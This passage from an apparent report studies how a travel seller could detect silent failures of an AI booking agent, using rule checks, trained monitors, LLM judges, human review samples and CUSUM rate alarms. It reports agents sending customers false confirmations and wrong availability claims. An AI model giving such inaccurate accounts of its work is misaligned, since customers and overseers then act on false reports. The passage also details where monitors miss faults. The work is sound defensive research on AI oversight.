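The totals check, the monitor and the judge catch similar shares of the failures, but their false alarm rates differ greatly. Because 99% of the invented seller's interactions are sound, even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Only about 3% of the monitor's alerts and 10% of the judge's would concern a faulty booking. An employee with 357 alerts to read each day may take a long time to reach one about a faulty booking, or may stop reading them, which would increase the detection lag again.

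The fixed checks had an advantage in this comparison because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures in the same runs. Dubey therefore collected 120 new runs and applied the checks unchanged. The totals check alone caught 54% of the failures, and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms, this time among 64 sound runs. Together they caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of the 8 failures that Dubey classed as hallucinated.

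Zero false alarms in 64 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 4.6%, which would give the invented seller about 90 false alarms a day. The evidence is stronger for the check on the form of tool results, which raised no alarm in 1,825 sound runs. That is compatible with at most three false alarms a day. This check caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content and 44% of those with loops, nearly always within one step, but none of the other introduced faults.

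The fixed checks also worked better than the monitor after a change of model. When Dubey ran the same 120 tasks with Llama 3.1, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on the 10 sound runs. The monitor, still calibrated on Qwen2.5, raised alarms on 75% of the sound runs. Its score for ranking failed runs above sound ones was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Dubey recalibrated it on Llama 3.1's runs, the score rose to 0.885.

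A travel seller would need to recalibrate the monitor after a new model or a software change, which is also when a repeated fault is likely to appear. Recalibrating requires a supply of sound runs from the new version. If that version is faulty and nobody has noticed, the seller may calibrate the monitor on faulty bookings, so that it treats them as normal.

The monitor and the judge had similar catch rates but caught different failures. The judge caught all 21 cases of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results. The monitor caught every case of corrupted results in the same data. Running both would catch more failures but produce two sets of false alarms. The judge's rates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 65% for the catch rate and 2% to 13% for false alarms.

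None of these tests took place at a working travel seller. Many of the tools were mock-ups, and the other tasks were research exercises, not bookings. The models were small and, by late 2026, well behind the best available. Llama 3.1 failed 110 of 120 tasks, which no seller would accept. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the arithmetic errors and omissions that the checks find easily, and a larger share of its remaining faults might be ones the checks miss. The 96% is therefore more useful as evidence that simple checks are worth having than as a forecast of how many faults they would catch.

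### Warnings partway through a conversation

A warning before the agent sends the command could prevent the faulty booking. Three systems from 2026 try to predict whether a run will fail from the steps taken so far. They differ mainly in what they need for training.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the most detailed labels. Their training data marks the decisive error in each failed run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They planted an error at a chosen step of a sound run, let the agents continue, and kept the run only if it failed. For failures that occurred naturally, language models proposed the decisive step, and a majority of further checks had to support it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read the run after every step and decide whether to continue or raise an alarm.

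The trained model raised a false alarm on 2.4% of successful runs and identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of failed ones. Its estimates were off by 0.59 steps on average. The tasks were mathematics, programming and general research, and it did noticeably worse on the research tasks, which are closest to a service agent's work. The false alarm rate may also be higher with live customers, because Zhang and colleagues removed any successful run with an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its purpose, and real customers who change their minds produce untidier conversations.

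An alarm at the decisive step gives the seller a chance to stop the next step, but if the decisive step is the booking command, the agent has already made the faulty booking. The seller often has little time to act anyway. Dubey tested the statistical monitor on runs from the same collection and found that 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error.

Huang and colleagues trained their monitor on 7,583 runs of τ²-bench, each labelled only as passed or failed. A program reduces every step to a record of the action, the tool, its inputs and its result. The monitor sorts these records into 16 types of event learned from the data, and a small neural network updates the estimated risk of failure after each one. The monitor doesn't call a language model during the conversation. It raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a level that about 90% of a separate set of successful runs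 never reached.

The operator chooses how many steps ahead the monitor looks for failure. Looking three steps ahead, it warned of 99.7% of failed runs and falsely flagged 12.3% of successful ones. The first warning came with an average of 17% of the run left, or two to three steps in a run of typical length. A version that predicted failure at any distance warned earlier, with 55% of the run left, but it caught only 87.8% of failures and falsely flagged 10.8% of successful runs. The false alarm rate ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%, above the 10% target at every setting. At the invented seller, the three-step version would flag nearly all 20 faulty interactions a day, along with about 244 sound ones.

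These results combine airline, retail and telecom tasks, and every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks are difficult. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured its performance on new tasks or new agents. This matters for a live seller, whose customers bring new requests every day.

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, also train on final outcomes, and one of their five datasets consists of conversations about booking appointments. To find where the signs of failure appear, they first had three language models read each failed conversation in full and rate how relevant every turn was to the failure. In the appointment conversations, only 5.4% of turns received a high rating, and the first came on average 84% of the way through, so a monitor that warns much sooner has little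 evidence to use.

Their method tries to find those few turns without anyone labelling them. It gives turn k a risk score s and a weight π, where the weights in a conversation add up to 1, and predicts the outcome from the weighted sum:

r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + πₜsₜ

During training, the prediction improves when more weight goes to the turns that distinguish failed conversations from successful ones. The true weights depend on the whole conversation, so another network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The system combines this weighted evidence with a simpler prediction that rises earlier but is less accurate. A setting between 0 and 1, called α, controls whether the alarm favours accuracy or speed.

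The best accuracy on the appointment conversations was 80.8%. Accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms in one figure, so it is a poor guide for a seller whose faults are rare. If 1% of bookings are faulty, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

| System | What it needs for training | How early it warns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs labelled at the step that went wrong | At the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs | 2.4% of sound runs |
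| Huang and colleagues, on τ²-bench | The final result of each run | With 17% to 55% of the run left, on average | 10.8% to 13.1% of successful runs |
| Baidya and colleagues, on appointments | The final result of each conversation | Adjustable, but strong evidence tends to appear 84% of the way through | Included in a best accuracy of 80.8% |

The tasks and measures differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. In each study, however, a small trained monitor did better than a general language model used as a judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43.2% of sound runs in the test by Zhang and colleagues, and it also did much worse than the trained monitor on τ²-bench. GPT-5.2 was 72.7% accurate on the appointment conversations. The monitors' developers made all these comparisons, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

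The small monitors are also cheaper and faster. Baidya and colleagues report that one judgement by GPT-5.2 on the appointment conversations cost about a cent and took almost three seconds, while one by their own system cost less than a thousandth of a cent and took 37 milliseconds. If the invented seller checked 15 turns in each of its 2,000 daily conversations, it would pay about $300 a day for GPT-5.2 and 25 cents for the small monitor.

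To train such a monitor, a seller has to know which of its past conversations failed. Baidya and colleagues point out that companies often already log outcomes, such as whether a case was resolved. For silent failures, those logs are wrong, and a monitor trained on them would learn to count a conversation that ended in a false confirmation as a success. The appointment data has a similar limit, since its failures are mostly loops and misunderstandings that stop the customer from completing a booking. A read-back can supply better labels, so it makes sense to build it before any of these monitors.

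### Wrong values and misread wishes

Some faults pass all of these checks. Suppose a hotel's price tool returns $140 for a room that costs $410. The result has the right form, the total adds up, and the agent has followed every required step. If the reservation record takes its price from the same source, the read-back shows $140 too. Dubey concludes that no monitor can detect a plausible wrong number from an agent's activity alone, and that finding it requires an outside reference. For the hotel room, that could be the rate on the hotel's website or the invoice it sends later.

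A read-back independently checks what the customer has booked, but not everything the agent tells her. If the agent searches with the wrong airport code and so tells her that Tuesday is full, there is no booking to read back. The seller could repeat the search with the airport codes from her existing ticket, which would catch this error but not a wrong answer about baggage or visas.

Errors are even harder to catch when the agent misunderstands what the customer wants. If it takes "Tuesday" to mean the Tuesday of the following week, the stored request contains the wrong date too, so the read-back finds no conflict. Only the customer knows that the date is wrong. The agent can help her notice by stating the full date before it acts: "Tuesday 8 December, one day after your current flight?" This works only if she reads the question carefully, and the simulated customer who ended up with the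 Detroit ticket had answered "yes".

The seller could also have a second language model extract the request from the conversation, and have the agent ask the customer whenever that version differs from its own. But two models may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The LLM judge in Dubey's study found every case where an agent had drifted from its goal, but a sudden change of goal is much easier to notice than a reasonable misreading of "Tuesday".

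The calculation for complaints still applies to these faults. If 5 of the invented seller's 20 daily faults are misread dates with a common cause, customers report 5% of them, and each report takes 10 days to arrive, the agent will make 70 such bookings before the first complaint, unless an employee reads one of the conversations sooner.

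## Choosing conversations for review

An employee who reads a conversation can recognise faults that automatic checks miss, such as an ambiguous "Tuesday" that the agent interpreted without asking. But reviewers at one American emergency call centre spend an average of 11.5 minutes on each call, according to *LogiDebrief* (2025). At that pace, the invented seller would need 48 people working eight hours a day to review all 2,000 daily conversations. It can realistically review only a few, and how it chooses them affects which faults it finds and how soon.

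### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of review. Suppose the seller's reviewers read 2% of conversations, or 40 a day, and recognise 70% of the faults in what they read. They then have a 1.4% chance of catching any given fault. By the same reasoning as for complaints, the average number of faulty interactions up to and including the first one a reviewer recognises is 1/(0.02 × 0.7), or about 71. Half the time the number is 50 or lower, and about one time in twenty it is more than 210.

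This calculation doesn't use the error rate, so the figure of 71 faults applies to good and bad agents alike, but a worse agent reaches it sooner. An agent makes 71 faults in 3.6 days if 1% of its interactions are faulty, and in 36 days if 0.1% are. If reviewers read each day's sample the following day, the agent makes another day's faults in the meantime, which brings the total to 91 at the 1% rate.

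When every customer waited 10 days to complain, 220 faults occurred before a complaint reached the seller, but only 87 did when the delays varied. A 2% random sample may therefore be no faster than waiting for complaints about faults that customers notice. Sampling helps far more with faults that customers cannot see. Complaints revealed the false claim that Tuesday is full only after 400 cases, but the sample still needs about 91 if reviewers can see the agent's searches as well as its messages.

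The sample has to be drawn from all conversations, including those the customer abandoned. Reviewers who read only the first 40 conversations of the morning may miss a fault that affects only evening flights. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a review of a live customer support agent in which conversations were drawn at random, regardless of their outcome or whether anyone suspected an error. The reviewers had passed an exam on examples with known answers and did not know which version of the agent they were reading.

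A stratified sample divides the conversations into groups, such as new bookings, date changes and refunds, and takes a set number from each. This helps to find faults that affect one uncommon type of request. Suppose 20 customers a day ask the invented seller to cancel half of a trip, and the agent gets every one wrong. If the seller reserves five of its 40 reviews for these requests, it reads a quarter of them and finds the fault after about 6 cases instead of 71. Faults elsewhere then take 81 cases to find instead of 71, which is a small increase, but the seller has to think of the right group beforehand.

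To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the seller has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all conversations. Otherwise, five faulty cancellations among 40 reviewed conversations would suggest an overall error rate of 12.5%, even though half-trip cancellations make up only 1% of conversations.

A risk-weighted sample gives suspicious conversations a higher chance of review. Warning signs include a full refund, a repeated payment or a customer who soon contacts the agent again. Some of these signs are too common to be much use alone. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 22% of contacts with the newest version of the agent led to another contact within 24 hours. At that rate, the invented seller would have about 440 suspicious conversations a day.

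Suppose a better set of warning signs picks out 100 conversations a day, which contain half of the 20 faults. If reviewers spend all 40 reviews on these, they recognise 2.8 faults a day, ten times as many as with a random sample, but they will never find a fault that leaves no warning sign. If they read 20 of the suspicious conversations and 20 of the others, they recognise about 1.5 faults a day, and they find a fault that leaves no warning sign after it has occurred 136 times on average.

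Reviewing a random share of conversations also lets the seller estimate the error rate without knowing how good its warning signs are. If it reads only suspicious conversations, a rise in recognised faults could mean that the agent has got worse or that the signs have got better. Targeted reviews therefore cannot replace random ones, but they are a good addition. According to ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers’ Guide* (2026), a small random sample is unlikely to include the best or worst calls.

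### What a seller can conclude from a clean sample

Suppose reviewers who miss nothing read 300 random conversations and find no faults. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. In general, when reviewers find no faults, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations they read.

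If reviewers catch 70% of faults, 300 reviews are equivalent to only 210 perfect ones, and the upper bound on the fault rate rises to 1.4%. The invented seller's reviewers need seven and a half days to read 300 conversations, and even if they find no faults, there could be as many as 29 faulty interactions a day. At the seller's actual fault rate of 1%, they would find no faults about one time in eight. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, they would have to read about 4,300 conversations without finding a fault, which would take 107 days.

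One day without a detected fault is very weak evidence that the agent is working well. Even after the bad software change, with 3% of interactions faulty, reviewers who read 40 conversations a day find no faults on 43% of days. Small groups within a stratified sample provide even weaker evidence. Finding no faults in five half-trip cancellations is compatible with the agent mishandling 45% of all such cancellations, even if the reviewers miss nothing.

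The bound also applies only to the version of the agent that produced the conversations. If an update arrived on the sixth day, most of the 300 reviews are of the old version, and the seller has to start the count again.

### Dodge's plan for a newly changed agent

A seller can review many of a new version's conversations at first and fewer once it has done well. Harold Dodge proposed a rule of this kind in 1943 for goods coming off a production line. According to Hryniewicz's *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes*, the rule is meant to keep the share of defective items in the output low.

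*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the steps of a continuous sampling plan. The inspector examines every item until a set number in a row, called the clearing number, have no defects. The inspector then examines only a fixed fraction of the items. After finding another defect, the inspector goes back to examining every item until the same number in a row have no defects.

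For a booking agent, let x be the chance that a reviewed conversation contains a fault that the reviewer recognises, which is the error rate times the catch rate. To reach i clean conversations in a row, the agent first has to reach i − 1. The next conversation then either completes the run or, with probability x, sends the count back to zero. The average number of conversations under full review is therefore

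[(1 − x)^(−i) − 1] / x

The table uses a clearing number of 100, a catch rate of 70% and a 2% sample after clearance.

| Faulty interactions | Average conversations under full review | Average conversations from clearance to the next recognised fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 104 | 71,400 |
| 1% | 146 | 7,140 |
| 3% | 350 | 2,380 |
| 10% | about 20,000 | 710 |

With a clearing number of 100, a version with a 10% error rate almost never gets past full review, but one with a 3% error rate has a 12% chance of clearing at the first attempt. A clearing number of 100 is therefore too low to reliably keep out the invented seller's bad software change. Raising it to 300 reduces that chance to 0.2%, but a version with the normal 1% error rate would then stay under full review for about 1,030 conversations, which would take 198 hours to read.

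Under full review, reviewers recognise the first fault after an average of 1.4 faulty interactions instead of 71. Full review is practical only while few customers use the new version. If the seller gives it 5% of the traffic, or 100 conversations a day, reading them all takes 19 hours a day. A normal version takes about a day and a half to pass review on 100 conversations in a row, and the seller can then give it more customers. Once it serves everyone, returning to full review would take 383 hours a day, so the seller would have to limit the review to the affected type of request or reduce the new version's share of customers.

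The basic calculations for factory inspection assume that each item has the same chance of a defect, independently of the others. Derman, Johns and Lieberman drop that assumption in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* and work out the limit on the average share of defects in the output for several modified plans. A booking agent can easily break the assumption. If groups mostly book at weekends, 100 conversations from a Tuesday morning may all be clean even though the agent mishandles group bookings. The seller should therefore require a clean run for each important type of request, as well as for the agent as a whole.

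### How much people review and what they miss

Customer service centres have long relied on small samples. Reviewers typically audit less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), and McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* gives the same figure for conversations. The emergency centre in *LogiDebrief* reviewed 3.32% of its calls. In ContactBabel's survey of 207 American contact centre managers and directors, 73% said they had too little time to analyse quality data, although a software company sponsored the published chapter. The invented seller's 2% is therefore low but realistic.

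Its 70% catch rate is an assumption, and there is little published evidence on how well people find an agent's faults in transcripts. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read 80 test conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If all of these were real defects, the first reader caught 8 of the second's 9, and the second caught 8 of the first's 15. These rates average 71%. The numbers are small, and the true catch rates could be lower because these figures leave out any defects both readers missed.

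Defects were fairly common in that sample, but a reviewer who reads 40 of the invented seller's conversations a day will come across a faulty one only every two or three days. Experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings also differed in other ways; for example, the radiologists knew the second was an experiment.

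*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. It found that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, but their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't measurably change. Both professionals and novices showed the effect. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

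None of these experiments used customer service transcripts, so the claim that booking reviewers behave the same way is an inference. In the closest test that used text, *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.

Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Transcript reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, so they may be affected less. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A reviewer who has seen no wrong bookings for a week might likewise start recording clumsy wording as a fault.

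If rarity lowered reviewers' catch rate from 88% to 70%, as it may have done for the radiologists, the invented seller would find a fault after 71 cases instead of 57. Doubling the sample would make a bigger difference, cutting the number from 71 to 36. The effect of rarity is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies, but only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. A seller can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the conversations they read.

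### LLM judges at low error rates

An LLM judge can read every conversation. With the rates of the judge that Dubey tested (a 54.8% catch rate and 5.2% false alarms), it would flag a similar number of the invented seller's conversations each day, whatever the error rate:

| Faulty interactions | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 104 | 1% |
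| 1% | 11 | 103 | 10% |
| 3% | 33 | 101 | 25% |

When the error rate triples from 1% to 3%, the number of flags rises only from 114 to 134. As the agent improves, reviewers therefore spend a larger share of their time on false alarms.

Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, tested 22 models on transcripts of real customer service calls from the phone company Dialpad. The models answered questions about the calls, including whether a human agent had carried out a required step, such as verifying the caller's identity. The strongest models answered 86% to 88% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A judge that was right 88% of the time on both faulty and sound conversations would catch about 18 of the invented seller's 20 daily faults but raise 238 false alarms.

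The study includes decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give a probability for each. Three of the best were 91% to 96% accurate on the yes-or-no questions when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%. A seller could accept those answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. But eight of the nine decision models chose "none of these" for only 6% to 27% of the customer requests that matched no item on the list. A judge that has to pick a fault from a list might pick one even when the conversation has none, so it may be safer to ask about each fault separately.

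Laskar and colleagues also had models judge AI agents that were resolving support issues. For this task, they measured the judges' agreement with two stronger models rather than with people. This agreement is a weak guide to how many faults a judge would catch, because all the models may miss the same ones.

Zhang, Wang and Lei compared a judge with human readers on test conversations with a food-ordering agent already in use. In one batch, the automatic quality gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems people confirmed. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects.

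In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug, but these notes could not trigger an alarm. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. Of the notes, 114 described problems with the order or its confirmation. The scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the judge marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

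A travel seller can avoid that mistake by giving its judge categories for wrong dates, prices, charges and confirmations, and by sending the conversations it flags to reviewers. But if every note counted as a flag, the judge would have flagged 57% of conversations. The two human readers found defects in 11% and 19% of the 80 conversations they read, so many of the notes may have been false alarms. Zhang, Wang and Lei did not measure the false alarm rate.

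The judge did best on errors visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did worst when it had to compare messages far apart. In one test, a customer asked the price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine, and then said to confirm the order. To evaluate the last step, the judge has to check it against what the agent proposed three turns earlier. A traveller who asks about baggage before agreeing to a new date creates the same problem. The judge should therefore be given the full conversation, the tool calls, and the reservation record from before and after any change.

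Judges can also do better than people on narrower tasks. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge using GPT-4o checked summaries of 522 support cases against three yes-or-no criteria. It matched an expert's answers better than human annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times as fast. But comparing a summary with a conversation is easier than finding an unknown fault, because the criteria specify what to look for.

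An LLM judge's error rates can change with its model and prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared how people and LLM judges scored the same retail and telecom conversations, and found that scoring differed systematically between models and prompts. A seller that changes the judge's model or prompt should measure its catch rate and false alarm rate again.

### From flags to an error rate

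If the seller knows how often its judge is wrong, it can estimate the true error rate from the number of flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags, which are faulty conversations that the judge catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags:

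flagged share = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The invented seller's judge flags 114 of 2,000 conversations, or 5.7%. Using the unrounded 5.696%, the true rate is (5.696 − 5.2) / (54.8 − 5.2) = 0.496 / 49.6 = 1%.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the seller had measured a false alarm rate of 4.7% instead of 5.2%, the same flags would imply an error rate of 2%. If it had measured 6%, the corrected error rate would be negative, which is impossible. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations, three of four corrected rates came out below zero, because the estimate of the false alarm rate was based on only three labels.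 *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero when the flagged share is below the false alarm rate.

A weak judge makes the problem worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Dividing by 0.496 roughly doubles any error in the flagged share. For a judge that catches 20% of faults, with the same false alarm rate, the division would multiply the error by almost seven. If the judge flags nothing, as in Zhang, Wang and Lei's batch of 100, the correction cannot recover the error rate.

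For the invented seller, a plain random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate than correcting the judge's figure. Its reviewers read 1,200 conversations in 30 days. If these are used to measure the judge's false alarm rate, that rate is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way, which makes the corrected error rate uncertain by 2.5 points. If the reviewers instead recognise 8 faults in the same 1,200 conversations, and their catch rate really is 70%, the error rate is between about 0.4% and 1.9%.

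### Combining the judge with human reviewers

The judge is more useful for choosing what people should read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates everything and experts rate a planned subsample. The human ratings remain the standard, and the judge's ratings make the estimate more precise.

The best split depends on the purpose. To measure the error rate as precisely as possible with 40 reviews, the invented seller should read about 8 flagged and 32 unflagged conversations, then weight the results by the size of each group. If reviewers miss nothing, this is as precise as 59 purely random reviews. To find more faults, it should read more of the flagged ones. A workable daily scheme does both:

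1. Automatic checks handle whatever software can settle from the reservation record, and the judge reads all 2,000 conversations for the rest. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, divides the work in this way.
2. The software draws 40 conversations at random from all 2,000, whether or not the judge has flagged them.
3. It draws another 40 at random from the 114 or so that the judge has flagged.
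4. Reviewers read all 80 in mixed order and record their verdicts before they see the judge's. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards it.
5. A second reviewer independently reads some of the 80, and a third settles disagreements, as in *HAS-Bench*.

At 11.5 minutes each, the 80 first readings take 15.3 hours a day, which is enough work for two full-time reviewers. The reviewers should recognise about three faults a day, compared with one every three or four days if they read only the 40 random conversations. Having second readers reread 10 of the 80 adds about two hours a day. The real time could differ a good deal, because the 11.5-minute figure comes from reviews of emergency calls, not hotel chats.

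The next table compares this scheme with others at 20 faults a day. It shows the average number of faulty interactions up to the first one a reviewer recognises, for a repeated fault that the judge always flags and for one it never flags.

| Daily reviews | Hours for first readings | Fault the judge always flags | Fault the judge never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random | 7.7 | 71 | 71 |
| 40 flagged | 7.7 | 4 | Never found |
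| 20 random and 20 flagged | 7.7 | 8 | 143 |
| 40 random and 40 flagged | 15.3 | 4 | 71 |
| 40 random and all flagged | about 29 | 1.4 | 71 |

A seller with only one reviewer has to decide how much to trust the judge. Splitting the 40 reviews evenly finds the flagged fault nine times as fast as random sampling, but doubles the wait for the other fault. Adding a second reviewer avoids this trade-off.

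Mixing in flagged conversations may also help reviewers notice faults. About 5% of the 80 conversations would be faulty, compared with 1% in a random sample, and Sawyer and Hancock's participants were less likely to miss an attack at 5% than at 1%. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same is true of people reading an AI agent's bookings.

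## Setting alarms on the error rate

If 60 bookings go wrong in a day instead of the usual 20, many of them probably share a cause. Software that counts faults can raise an alarm before anyone knows the cause. Read-backs and similar checks test one conversation at a time, but an alarm on the error rate combines their results with other signals from thousands of conversations.

### Signals across many conversations

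The delays in this table are rough estimates for a seller like the invented one.

| Signal | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failed checks, such as a mismatch in a read-back | Seconds, or hours if a supplier confirms late | Misses faults the checks cannot see, such as a misread "Tuesday" |
| Handovers to staff | Minutes | Falls if the agent gets worse at passing on problems |
| Bookings that customers cancel within a day | Hours | Many customers simply change their minds |
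| Repeat contacts | Up to a day | Most have nothing to do with a fault |
| Refunds | Minutes if the agent issues them, weeks if the customer has to ask | Rise after storms and supplier cancellations |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Few wronged customers complain |

Normal daily variation can easily hide a small rise in faults. The invented seller has about 440 repeat contacts a day from its 2,000 customers. Suppose 60% of customers with a faulty booking contact it again. The bad software change adds 40 faulty bookings a day, which lead to about 15 extra repeat contacts. The daily number varies by about 18 by chance, so one day's figures would not reveal the change.

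Narrower signals are easier to interpret. Total refunds rise whenever a storm closes an airport, but full refunds to customers who asked to cancel only one of two flights should be close to zero. Counting those refunds could have exposed cases like Colleen McCarthy's at Delta within hours. Handovers to staff need alarms for both rises and falls, since a sudden fall may mean that the agent has stopped recognising requests it cannot handle.

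### Why satisfaction and uptime can look good

In July 2026, a few weeks before McCarthy's complaint, Delta's chief operating officer said that its digital improvements, including Concierge, had raised its Net Promoter Score during disruptions by more than 25 points, according to PYMNTS. This score is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a company minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. At the invented seller, the bad software change gives another 2% of customers a faulty booking. Even if all of them switched from recommending the seller to being unhappy with it, the score would fall by only 4 points, and faster rebooking for everyone else could easily hide that drop.

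The real fall would probably be smaller at first, because a survey sent right after the chat reaches customers while they still believe the false confirmation.

Netflix has the same difficulty with averages. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that the average time a film takes to start can stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer. Netflix's engineers treat those long waits as a severe defect even when they are rare, so their tests compare the whole distribution of waiting times.

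Uptime, the share of time a system responds, is even less informative, because a system can pass ordinary health checks while failing silently. An account of running AI agents, published by the open-source cloud software foundation CNCF, lists the usual monitoring questions as whether the service is up, how fast it responds and whether there are errors. It adds another that those measures do not cover: "Did the agent actually do what it said it did?"

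### A daily threshold and a running total

The simplest alarm on the error rate is a fixed daily threshold. Suppose for now that a perfect check labels every interaction as faulty or sound the moment it ends. With 20 faults on a normal day, an alarm set at 28 goes off by chance about every 20 days. If the bad change arrives in the morning, the count at midnight will almost certainly exceed 28, but if it arrives late in the evening, the alarm may not go off until the end of the next day. On average, the agent makes about 42 faulty bookings between the change and the alarm.

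Part of this delay comes from waiting until midnight. Surgeons can face a similar delay when they monitor complications. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* that a chart that totals results over a month or a quarter detects a change more slowly than one updated after each operation.

CUSUM, the running total that Dubey's monitor uses within a single run, can also track the error rate across conversations. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it by comparing two explanations of the data. For the invented seller, either the error rate is still 1% or it has risen to 3%. A fault is 0.03/0.01 = 3 times as likely under the second explanation, and a sound interaction is 0.97/0.99 = 0.98 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all the interactions since a suspected change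 measures how strongly they support a rise. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each interaction changes a total by a fixed step:

- each fault adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10
- each sound interaction subtracts 0.020, because ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020

The seller doesn't know when the change happened, so it needs the highest total over all possible starting points. One rule produces this without storing any old data:

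new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + step)

When the total would fall below zero, the interactions so far favour the normal rate, so the total resets to zero. Without this floor, months of good service would build up a large negative total, and a new run of faults would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off.

It takes about 54 sound interactions to cancel one fault. At the normal rate, there is one fault in every 100 interactions, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 3%, there is one in every 33, and the total climbs. Its average gain per interaction is

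0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.01316

If the alarm threshold is 6, detection takes about 6/0.01316 = 456 interactions, or 5.5 hours at 2,000 interactions a day. These interactions include 14 faults, compared with 42 under the fixed daily threshold, which had a similar number of false alarms.

At the normal rate, the total loses an average of d = 0.00922 per interaction. For a threshold h, the standard approximation for the number of interactions between false alarms is

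(e^h − h − 1) / d

With h = 6, this comes to about 43,000 interactions, or one false alarm every three weeks. The approximation ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last fault usually carries the total past 6. Allowing for both overshoot and the floor gives a false alarm about once a month and a detection delay of roughly 420 interactions.

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, so the seller can make false alarms much rarer while delaying real ones only slightly. Raising the threshold by ln 2, or 0.69, roughly doubles the time between false alarms and delays a real alarm by about 53 interactions, in which the agent makes fewer than two faults.

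The total also helps to date the change. Cordier and colleagues take the period from the last time the total was zero until the alarm, and subtract the number of complications expected in that period from the actual number. If the invented seller's period contains 456 interactions and 14 faults, that is about 9 more faults than it would normally expect. The start of the period is only an estimate, but it tells staff roughly where to begin looking for affected bookings.

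### When the checks are partial, late or wrong

The 5.5-hour figure assumes that the seller learns the outcome of every interaction immediately and without error. If the seller checks only 2% of interactions, or 40 a day, it takes 11 days to check the same number, 456. By then the agent has made about 680 faulty bookings.

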